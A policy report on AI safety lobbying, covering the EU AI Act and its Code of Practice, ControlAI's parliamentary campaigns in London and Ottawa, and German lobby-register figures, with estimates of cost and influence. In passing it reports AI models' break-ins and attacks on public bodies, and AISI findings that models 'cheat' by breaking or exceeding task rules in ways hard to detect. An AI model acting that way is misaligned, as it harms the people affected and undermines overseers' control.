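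### What the Code requires of outside evaluators

The Act left much of the detail to the Code of Practice, so the same arguments resumed in late 2024. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the Code went through three drafts and missed its original May 2025 deadline.

The Future of Life Institute recorded its aims in the Bundestag's lobby register. Its June 2024 entry, *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), lists only the regulation of general-purpose models as its goal for the AI Act. By 30 June 2025 the institute had replaced this with *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025), which asks for the Code to require review by qualified and independent third parties. The new entry is dated ten days before the Code's publication, but the request was at least three years old.

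The final safety chapter largely meets the demand for external testing. Companies that sign must test models with systemic risk themselves and also have qualified, independent external evaluators test them. A company can skip the external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or if it made an early effort to find suitable evaluators and failed. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

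The Code's requirement for outside testing falls well short of what the institute wanted in 2022 and 2023. No notified body certifies the model before release. The company chooses its own evaluators, makes the first judgement about whether an exception applies, and can avoid the requirement by not signing the Code. Still, the Act itself does not require outside testing, so the Code added something that Microsoft had tried to keep out of the law in 2023.

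The companies may have cared more about other parts of the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* cites a non-profit representative who said the industry had resisted external evaluation, but not nearly as hard as it had resisted the copyright rules. OpenAI and Anthropic had also acknowledged a need for independent audits before release, as Brakel and Uuk noted in 2023.

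Companies had more success elsewhere in the Code. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The second draft had required companies to check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. The third draft reduced this to "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information. The copyright chapter still survived, and EPRS (2025), the Parliament's research service, counts five measures in the final version, including respecting website owners' objections to data collection.

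Other opponents attacked the Code as a whole. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German register, called the draft's rules too prescriptive and possibly dangerous. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The Commission published the Code anyway, about two months late.

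### Did companies have privileged access to the drafting?

The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in drafting the Code, but it invited only the companies that develop models to workshops with the experts leading the work. Nearly half of the invited companies were from the US. Other participants attended large online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and could not speak or comment freely. These participants never received the promised minutes of the company workshops, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources. Civil society got a workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

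Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partnership award, and another, the think tank CEPS, had large technology companies as paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments, so they may have had little influence over the text. But participants outside the company workshops depended partly on those summaries to get their views across.

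The two groups asked the Commission to comment on these criticisms before publishing their report in April 2025, but it did not answer them. In June they complained to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions. They alleged conflicts of interest and said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). Later that month Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

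There is a reasonable case for meeting companies separately, because they know how they test their models and a voluntary Code is of little use if nobody signs it. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily. None of this explains why the organisers would withhold the minutes.

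Safety researchers were in a better position than most civil society groups. As lobbyists, they had no access to the company workshops, but some, such as Markus Anderljung, helped write the safety chapter. Writers' organisations and anti-discrimination groups complained that they had little influence, and the sections that mattered most to them became weaker.

### The Omnibus

In July 2025, technology businesses and some of their customers pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act. The Commission refused, as IAPP reported in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which offered a delay mainly for high-risk systems. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026) summarises an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that compares the proposal with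 technology companies' requests article by article.

The main public opposition to the Omnibus came from rights and consumer groups. In Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, more than 50 organisations and researchers defended a rule that made companies enter their system in a public database if they decided it was exempt from the high-risk duties. The Commission expected abolishing the rule to save about €100 per company. The Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, Pour Demain, SaferAI and CeSIA were not among the signatories. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* also objected to the Omnibus, partly because the Commission had presented major changes as technical ones.

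Talks between the Parliament and the Council broke down in the spring of 2026. According to the National Law Review, one point of disagreement was how the Act should treat products such as medical devices, which already have their own safety laws.

Safety organisations deserve little credit for the final Omnibus leaving the enforcement date for general-purpose models unchanged. The main delays the Commission proposed were for high-risk systems, so nobody had to defeat a proposal to keep that date. Developers also had less to gain from a delay, because they had been subject to the duties since August 2025 and most of the leading ones had signed the Code.

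### Asks and outcomes

| Decision | What safety organisations asked for | What companies asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Council text, 2021–22 | Duties for the original developer | Duties only for businesses that put a model to high-risk use (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI) | Some duties in principle, with the details left to the Commission |
| Final Act, 2023: scope | The same duties for all general-purpose systems | Rules only for the most capable models (Microsoft); much lighter rules (Mistral's Cédric O) | Basic duties for all, heavier ones for models with systemic risk |
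| Final Act, 2023: outside checks | Assessment by a notified body before release | No references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Providers evaluate their own models |
| Final Act, 2023: customers | Know-your-customer checks | Microsoft and OpenAI had backed similar ideas | No such duty |
| Final Act, 2023: oversight | An independent EU body | – | An AI Office inside the Commission |
| Code of Practice, 2024–25 | Review by qualified, independent third parties | Fewer requirements (Meta, Google, Microsoft) | External evaluation, with two exceptions |
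| Omnibus, 2025–26 | – (rights groups asked to keep public registration) | Delayed enforcement | High-risk duties delayed, general-purpose enforcement date unchanged |

The safety organisations' requests in the table come mainly from the Future of Life Institute, which published more of its demands than most. A dash means only that the table lists no request. Other groups may have asked for different things in private.

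### What else could explain the rules

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year after general-purpose systems entered the Council's text, so the release cannot explain why they were included. It is a much better explanation for the change between February 2023, when the Council and Parliament were both still postponing the question, and March, when Parliament's lead negotiators wanted strict rules. The safety organisations had been asking for much the same thing throughout, so their lobbying does not explain the timing. But the draft articles they had ready may have helped when politicians suddenly wanted them.

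MEPs also had their own aims. The Greens and the Left had already proposed classing systems of indeterminate use as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute noted that Voss had earlier suggested a version of the definition of a general-purpose system that it used in its 2022 draft. Benifei kept defending the rules long after the vote. In March 2025, he and Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the Council, told the Commission that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they called on it to reject any Code that failed to reflect this.

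Rights groups may have had at least as much influence as safety groups. Ten organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now, backed regulating developers in an October 2022 letter, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). In April 2023 researchers from several organisations argued against exempting general-purpose AI in the AI Now Institute's *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, which had more than 50 signatories. Rights and consumer groups also had better access to Parliament than safety groups. Schyns's list of the ten organisations with the most recorded MEP meetings on AI up to January 2023 includes the consumer body BEUC with 18, EDRi with 11 and AlgorithmWatch with 9, but no safety organisation.

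Copyright holders can claim the most credit for two of the four basic duties in Article 53, the copyright policy and the summary of training content. Neither was among the Future of Life Institute's main recommendations in July 2023. Any estimate of the effect of safety lobbying should therefore exclude them, even though they apply to the same companies.

When an EU rule matches what an organisation asked for, the EU might still have adopted it without that organisation's lobbying. If a match were enough to prove influence, Microsoft could claim credit for the heavier duties on the most capable models, and The Future Society might too. Failed requests are also useful evidence. The institute did not get its know-your-customer checks in 2023, even though Microsoft and OpenAI had supported similar ideas. It did get an AI Office, but Parliament had already proposed one, and the Office is part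 of the Commission rather than independent.

Safety lobbying most plausibly influenced the requirement for external evaluation. The institute had asked for outside assessment since 2022, Microsoft had opposed references to independent experts, and the requirement appeared in the Code after being left out of the Act. But the experts who wrote the Code may have favoured it without any lobbying. An account from one of them, or a draft that adopted distinctive wording from a filing, would be stronger evidence than the match between the institute's request and the Code.

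### From the field into official posts

Some people who once sent the Commission advice now advise it officially. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the 2021 Cambridge submission, chairs the Act's scientific panel. The vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who previously led The Future Society. The Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act* lists feedback on the panel from November 2024, before the panel began work.

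These appointments could affect policy for longer than a successful amendment, and no estimate of lobbying costs includes the years of research that led to them. They do not mean that the organisations control the panel, since its members are supposed to give independent advice and the Commission makes the decisions. People who have studied catastrophic risk for years are also obvious candidates for a panel on systemic risk.

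The technology industry also benefits when people change jobs, usually by hiring them from government. Schyns reported in 2023 that three-quarters of Google's and Meta's EU lobbyists had previously worked for a public body at EU or national level. Cédric O's move from government to Mistral may have mattered more than any of those hires.

By November 2026 the safety organisations were mainly asking the Commission to use powers it already had. That month The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain issued an open letter, joined by the MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. Uuk reports that they called on the Commission to follow its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also asked the EU to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

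The signatories wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, among other things, even though the Code already required outside evaluators.

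## What has safety advocacy in London cost, and what has it achieved?

By the end of November 2026, safety campaigners in London had won public support from more than 125 parliamentarians, but no new law. ControlAI, the group that recruited the parliamentarians, had about three full-time staff working on this, at an estimated cost of €0.4 million a year. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. But he cited warnings from AISI, and a series of serious AI incidents had also alarmed politicians, so it is uncertain how much the campaign contributed to his promise.

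The cost has to be an estimate because lobbyists in the UK disclose even less about their budgets than those in Brussels.

### What British disclosure covers

Government departments publish lists of the outside organisations that ministers meet, and the Register of Consultant Lobbyists covers firms that lobby the government for paying clients. Neither gives lobbying budgets. The register excludes companies' own lobbyists, so a company could double its government-affairs team in London without leaving any public record of the change.

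In a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026, lgonza (a username) and a colleague also note that there are no public data on lobbyists' meetings with MPs or special advisers (ministers' political appointees), or on informal contacts. Most of ControlAI's work is therefore missing from public records, because it mainly meets backbench MPs and peers. As a result, most of the figures for its campaign come from ControlAI itself.

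The industry concentrates on ministers, whose meetings are easier to count. lgonza found at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies from October 2024 to December 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of the 530, about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 the study lists for all non-industry groups combined. Twelve AI organisations also hired consultant lobbyists, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each used three firms.

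According to the study, industry voices outnumbered non-industry voices at that department by 8.7 to 1. The published totals don't quite agree, since this ratio fits 36 non-industry meetings better than 28, but the imbalance is large on either count.

The comparison of 530 meetings with one is less informative. More than 50 organisations shared the 530, an average of about ten each at most, and ControlAI was mostly trying to meet other people. The authors say it is not a like-for-like comparison. The total also covers AI policy in general, and safety groups would have had little reason to attend a meeting about, say, where to build a data centre.

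### How ControlAI recruits parliamentarians

ControlAI started contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament. lgonza describes its method as a funnel with five steps:

1. Staff contact parliamentarians they have never met.
2. They brief those who agree to a meeting, usually one at a time, on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction.
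3. They ask the parliamentarian to sign a short statement.
4. They encourage signatories to speak publicly about the risk.
5. They help supporters to take action in Parliament, such as holding a debate or proposing an amendment.

In the four-sentence statement, signatories recall that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for action on extinction risk. They credit specialised AI with boosting growth and public services, but warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They ask the UK to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, but the statement doesn't include that demand. Keir Starmer's Labour government had promised AI legislation, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, so a Labour MP could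 sign without departing far from party policy.

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 from Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 from the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office, and about 48.5% of the politicians it met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards. If all 160 meetings had been with such politicians, about 78 would have signed at that rate. Many of the remaining 47 or so signatories presumably signed by email or just before a meeting. ControlAI also gives members of the public tools for writing to their representatives, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to the 10,000 or more UK emails sent this way.

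Recruitment seems to have slowed. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported more than 110 UK supporters in an account of results up to January 2026, and by May there were 125. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the number as "more than 125". That count may be out of date, but recruitment could also have slowed because the most receptive politicians probably signed first.

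Some supporters want things that ControlAI does not campaign for. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. These aims are consistent, but a government could please many signatories by spending more on British AI without ever restricting a frontier model.

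### What the campaign costs

Miotti describes ControlAI's budget as small "compared to the scale of the problem" and gives no figure, but the budget can be roughly estimated from staff numbers. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time employees in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on UK parliamentary advocacy. The Future of Life Institute spent about €137,000 per full-time lobbyist in Brussels. At that rate, three people would cost about €410,000 a year, or €550,000 for the 16 months it took to reach 125 signatures. The whole organisation would cost between €1.2 million and €2.1 million a year.

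Pay and office costs in London may differ from those in Brussels, and the institute's rate includes a consultancy, which ControlAI does not use for lobbying in the UK. The €410,000 also excludes work that may have made politicians more willing to meet ControlAI. Miotti counts 18 media articles that resulted from its work and 14 videos made with online creators, who have a combined total of more than 20 million subscribers. Its mailing list has over 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK. The true cost of the UK campaign therefore lies between the cost of three staff and that of the whole organisation, which also works in North America and Germany.

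### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and political setting. The study describes all of them as well known and relatively successful. The last column below divides each campaign's total by its length in years and its parliamentary staff, using the study's figures.

| Campaign | Support gained | Length | Parliamentary FTE | Supporters per FTE per year |
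|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 80 now, over 130 at peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 1–3 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
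| Results UK (international development) | over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 councillors | 2 months | 1–3 | – |
| Greenpeace Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 12 months | unknown | – |

The study rates ControlAI's campaign among the fastest and most efficient in the group. Its overall rate was high, at about 94 supporters a year, but its lead in efficiency is less certain. Zero Hour, which the study treats as the closest match, did better than ControlAI per member of staff if it had one full-time parliamentary lobbyist and worse if it had two. The study does not establish which number is correct.

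MPs are worth counting separately because peers can only delay most bills, and members of the devolved legislatures have no vote at Westminster. ControlAI had the support of about 46 MPs, a gain of roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour gained 192 over a much longer period, also about 35 a year, and the People's Pledge gained 87 in one year.

Averages over a campaign's whole life also favour young campaigns. Results UK is 40 years old, and nobody would expect it to keep adding parliamentarians at its initial rate. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs before the 2024 election and 49 after it, while ControlAI's support hasn't yet been tested by an election. The councillor and voter campaigns are little evidence of how hard it is to persuade parliamentarians.

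According to the study, ControlAI started with none of six advantages, such as founders with political connections, celebrity backers or existing public concern, while each of the other campaigns had at least one. That makes its results more impressive. But the British government had already created AISI in 2023 and hosted a summit that year at Bletchley Park, where governments acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. ControlAI's statement could also cite warnings from AI companies, and few campaigns against an industry can cite the industry itself.

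The authors declare a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI and whose founders and members include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and had a chance to comment on the draft. These ties are a reason to be careful with the authors' judgements about staffing, starting advantages and how hard the request was to accept. They don't cast doubt on the signatures, which are public.

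The study calls more funding for ControlAI's outreach one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, but it includes no costs and does not measure policy change. The Big Ask preceded the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum. Both relied on wide public support as well as on MPs. The Big Ask mobilised about 200,000 letter-writers and more than 100 organisations, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. ControlAI had no comparable result at the same stage, which the study acknowledges when it warns that many campaigns stall between parliamentary support and legislation.

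### From signatures to legislation

ControlAI counts two House of Lords debates on superintelligence, held in January 2026, among its results. In the first, on 8 January, a peer asked ministers to recognise a threat of human extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and seek an international ban. In the second, on 29 January, a speaker pointed to the Warnock committee, whose work on fertility treatment shaped rules in other countries, and thought Britain could again set a standard before the technology arrived. Transcripts of both debates are on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary records.

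Ministers did not offer a law. On 3 February, Berger asked when superintelligence might arrive. The government whip Lord Leong replied that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, and he pointed to AISI's work on serious risks, according to Parallel Parliament.

PauseAI, another campaign group, was also active. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for helping to prepare it, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). Some politicians who signed ControlAI's statement may have first heard about the risk elsewhere.

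The first legislative proposal came on 18 March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's help, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that was reasonably likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale, seriously damage national security or cause severe harm to human life. Ministers would also have had to report on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests that the amendment could have produced the world's first legal definition of superintelligence.

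MPs had not considered the amendment by early May. On 14 May the government brought the cyber security bill back in a new session, as Parallel Parliament records, so the proposal could continue. Peers later proposed shutdown powers of their own, which suggests that the Commons had not added any. The government rejected the idea. According to Mondaq, a kill switch would need international agreement on when and how to use it. A British order might well stop a data centre in Slough, but it would not stop copies of the same model in Virginia.

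ControlAI also had a much more ambitious bill ready. Its UK web page invited parliamentarians to introduce the bill and carried an endorsement from the actor Stephen Fry. Sobel introduced it on 8 September. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and to monitor and restrict its "precursors", the resources that someone could use to build it. The bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can disable or evade the human authorities responsible for it. A developer might not know whether a system fits that definition until after building it, so the bill would have to rely heavily on its controls on precursors.

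Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but guarantees no time for further debate. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* says backbench bills usually fail for lack of parliamentary time. A roadworks bill that the Conservative MP Mark Francois introduced the same way never reached its second reading, the first full debate on a bill (Hansard Society, *Parliament Matters Bulletin*, 2024). The Commons takes most such bills on Fridays, when a single shout of "Object" can block any that MPs have not debated. On one Friday in July 2025, MPs blocked a series of bills this way within minutes (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

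Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November. It is unclear whether MPs debated it that day, but without government support it had almost no chance of becoming law. Sobel, who had aims beyond passing it, described the warning about superintelligence as "an early warning shot" in an article for PoliticsHome and argued that AI safety must form part of Britain's G20 presidency.

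A letter to Burnham, published by ControlAI, followed on 11 September. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They asked Burnham to back Sobel's bill and to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Fewer Westminster politicians signed the letter than the earlier statement, which 93 had signed by May. But the letter asked for more, since it supported a ban, and campaigners may have had only a few days to collect signatures.

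The government said the bill was not the right approach, but it was still considering narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). At the Labour conference that autumn, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary energy and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model.

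John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on other people's work without a licence risks being sued but is unlikely to be committing a crime. A developer with enough licensed data could lawfully train a frontier model in Britain, so copyright law is a poor substitute for the ban that ControlAI wants.

Others in Parliament wanted legislation for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill to deal with threats to human rights. The Labour MP Darren Jones urged the United Nations to intervene over the unsafe development of superintelligence. If the government eventually proposes a law, ControlAI will be only one of several groups that can claim to have influenced it.

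### The campaign, the break-ins and a new prime minister

ControlAI already had its 125 signatures, two debates and the shutdown amendment when the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public in July 2026, so the break-ins cannot explain those results. The campaign deserves much of the credit, even if wider press coverage of AI made some politicians easier to persuade.

The later events are harder to attribute. On 16 July, after ControlAI had been contacting parliamentarians for 19 months, a minister told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill and relying on AISI to understand advanced models. The minister's answer, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), included no plan to restrict frontier AI. By September the government was considering measures on national security, and by the end of November Burnham had made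 AI safety a personal priority.

Breese links the growing pressure for legislation to several events in those months. Reports that AI agents had attacked public bodies in Australia, the US and Canada followed the July break-ins, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Britain also had a new prime minister, who had given his AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings by the end of July, before Sobel introduced his bill.

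On 30 November Burnham set out his plan to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* says that he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety and will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He proposed four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can notice and stop it when it goes wrong.
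- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of criminals.

The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that leaders would sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, but announced no law requiring them to cooperate.

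The plan partly matches what the campaigners had asked for. In their September letter, they asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency, and within weeks he told his party's conference that AI would be "centre stage" at the G20. But the UK was going to chair the G20 anyway, and AI safety was an obvious subject for a government that already ran the best-known testing institute. The campaigners also wanted to prohibit superintelligence, whereas Burnham wanted humans to keep control of AI, a principle that few companies would oppose in public. He also disclosed that hackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week, which gave him a domestic reason to act.

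ControlAI may still have helped, because it had a bill ready when the break-ins made politicians look for a response, and it had already found MPs and peers willing to speak. The break-ins and the change of prime minister are the more likely reasons for the government's shift, since ministers gave much the same answer in July as in February and changed course only after those events.

### Advice from inside and outside government

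AISI was central to Burnham's explanation. He told MPs that the institute believed, though it was not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He also asked AISI to publish its briefing letter to him. Two days before the committee hearing, he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research. The published account of his decision mentions neither ControlAI nor Sobel's bill, although politicians rarely name the campaigns that influence them.

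AISI's warnings may be easier for ministers to use than ControlAI's because they come from the government's own staff and rest on tests of actual models. Mondaq describes AISI research on "cheating", when a model breaks the rules of a task or goes beyond it. The findings suggest that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, especially in cybersecurity.

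This kind of expertise costs far more than ControlAI's campaign. The Associated Press puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million for the British institute. That is public money for testing and research, so it does not count as advocacy spending, but it shows what outside advisers might gain by helping to persuade a government to create such a body.

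The government set up AISI in 2023, before ControlAI began briefing Parliament, so ControlAI's campaign cannot have led to its creation. Researchers outside government who advised ministers and officials at the time are more likely to have influenced the decision, though private advice leaves little public record, and the government had its own reasons for wanting to lead on AI. Two organisations that mainly offer officials research and policy advice are GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank on extreme risks.

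Their spending on this advice is even harder to establish than ControlAI's. One published figure is a 2025 grant of $756,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to GovAI, including $696,000 in matching pledges, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. This is a single grant, not a yearly budget, and GovAI also works on EU policy. The Register of Consultant Lobbyists does not record when an official reads a GovAI paper or phones one of its researchers, and nobody publishes a count of such conversations to compare with ControlAI's 160 meetings.

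## What has been tried in Ottawa, Berlin, Paris and other capitals?

Safety organisations in Ottawa and Berlin have tried to influence national governments with few paid staff. In Ottawa, one ControlAI employee briefed more than 100 MPs and senators in about nine months, and parliamentary committees heard evidence on superintelligence. In Berlin, the think tank KIRA spent between €110,001 and €120,000 on lobbying in 2025. Elsewhere, volunteers in PauseAI's national chapters do much of the work, and the chapters share one small central budget.

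### Ottawa: one lobbyist and several hearings

Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who previously worked with Yoshua Bengio at the Quebec institute Mila, leads ControlAI's work in Canada. He works much as ControlAI's staff do in London. In May 2026, lgonza wrote that Buteau had met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI now claims more than 120 in "just over 9 months".

Registrants under Canada's lobbying rules must file a monthly report on each oral, arranged communication with a designated public office holder, according to the Office of the Commissioner of Lobbying of Canada's *Recent Monthly Communication Reports*. These office holders include MPs and senators, so the registry covers meetings of a kind that leave no public record in Britain. It does not require organisations to declare what they spend on lobbying.

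The page *Samuel Buteau* on Lobbied, a third-party site that republishes lobbying data, shows 114 communications in a year for Secure Future Research Ltd, which trades as ControlAI. Some politicians appear more than once, so these are not 114 different people. ControlAI claims that Buteau briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026 alone. This is plausible, because the site names 27 people for that month and lists three more days of contact without names. A senior officer's name can appear on an organisation's reports even if someone else held the meeting, but Andrea Miotti wrote in March that ControlAI had only one staffer in Canada.

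At the Future of Life Institute's Brussels rate of about €137,000 a year per full-time lobbyist, nine months of Buteau's work would cost about €103,000, or roughly €1,000 for each lawmaker briefed. At the same rate, ControlAI's London campaign would cost about €3,400 per meeting. The real gap is probably smaller, because the London staff also helped to draft legislation and the Ottawa figure excludes the time ControlAI's leaders spent testifying.

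ControlAI asked Canadian politicians to support its *Campaign Statement* calling for Canada to negotiate an international regime "to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI". This went further than its statement for British politicians, which did not call for a ban. The AI Governance Tracker, a third-party website, lists nine MPs and seven senators as supporters of the Canadian statement. They include Liberals, Conservatives and a member of the Bloc Québécois, and three of the Liberals have served as cabinet ministers.

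Those 16 signatories are about 13% of the lawmakers briefed, compared with nearly half in London. The stronger request may explain some of the difference, and ControlAI has had less time to collect signatures in Canada. The total also depends on how to count the Bloc's Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all his party's MPs. The Bloc won 22 seats at the 2025 election, so his signature could more than double the number of supporters, though it is not known how many of his colleagues would have signed individually. The lobbying data show that ten of the 16 met ControlAI between February and June 2026. Those meetings may well have helped to persuade them, but the data do not show whether each meeting came before the signature.

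Miotti says ControlAI's work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk, and ControlAI did play a prominent part in them. Miotti himself testified to the House of Commons ethics committee, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #24 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. Connor Leahy, speaking to the same committee, asked Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil, according to a House of Commons of Canada transcript. ControlAI co-founder Gabriel Alfour spoke at the same session as Leahy. Leahy also appeared before a Senate committee on 15 April 2026 as ControlAI's US director, according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026).

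It is less clear that ControlAI caused the hearings. The Senate committee was already studying AI in information and communication technology and could have invited a safety group anyway. The House ethics committee also heard from AI Governance and Safety Canada, a domestic group, and from Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has worked on AI safety for much longer than ControlAI. ControlAI's briefings are a plausible reason for the committee's interest, but that claim rests on the campaign's own account. The government was also free to ignore what the witnesses said.

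### Canada's proposal for an international board

ControlAI's campaign may not have led to Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board. ControlAI does not mention the board in its account of its Canadian work, and an earlier discussion between heads of government and technology companies could also explain the proposal. If the campaign did lead to it, that would be a much larger success than a hearing.

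In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney and other leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Canadian company Cohere. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that Sam Altman had proposed a forum in which countries could agree on AI standards (Hemmadi, 2026). Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. He had chaired that body, so he probably did not need a campaign group to suggest the comparison.

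Lehane runs OpenAI's global affairs and has a reason to give Altman credit. He also describes a forum for shared standards, which is quite different from the prohibition ControlAI wants. The briefings may have made Canadian MPs more receptive to an international body, but there is no good reason to credit the proposal to Buteau's work.

### Berlin: what organisations declare

Germany's lobby register covers attempts to influence the federal government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. An organisation must register once it makes 30 relevant contacts in three months; the threshold was 50 before a reform in 2024. Writing to 25 MPs and five ministers is enough, according to Allianz Rechtssicherheit's *Handreichung Lobbyregister 2024* (2023), a guide for non-profits.

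Unlike the EU register, the German one requires non-profits to declare their lobbying costs, in steps of €10,000, as well as their staff. They must also name any donor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of total donations. Since the reform, they can no longer withhold financial information. The organisations still supply the figures themselves, though heise online's *Lobbying* reports that the Bundestag's administration plans to fine those that make false entries more readily.

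The following figures come from the organisations' entries in the Bundestag's register.

| Organisation | Period | Lobbying costs | Lobbying staff | Named lobbyists | Donations received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIRA | 2024 | €40,001–50,000 | 1.20 FTE | 2 | €140,001–150,000 |
| KIRA | 2025 | €110,001–120,000 | 2.25 FTE | 3 | €170,001–180,000 |
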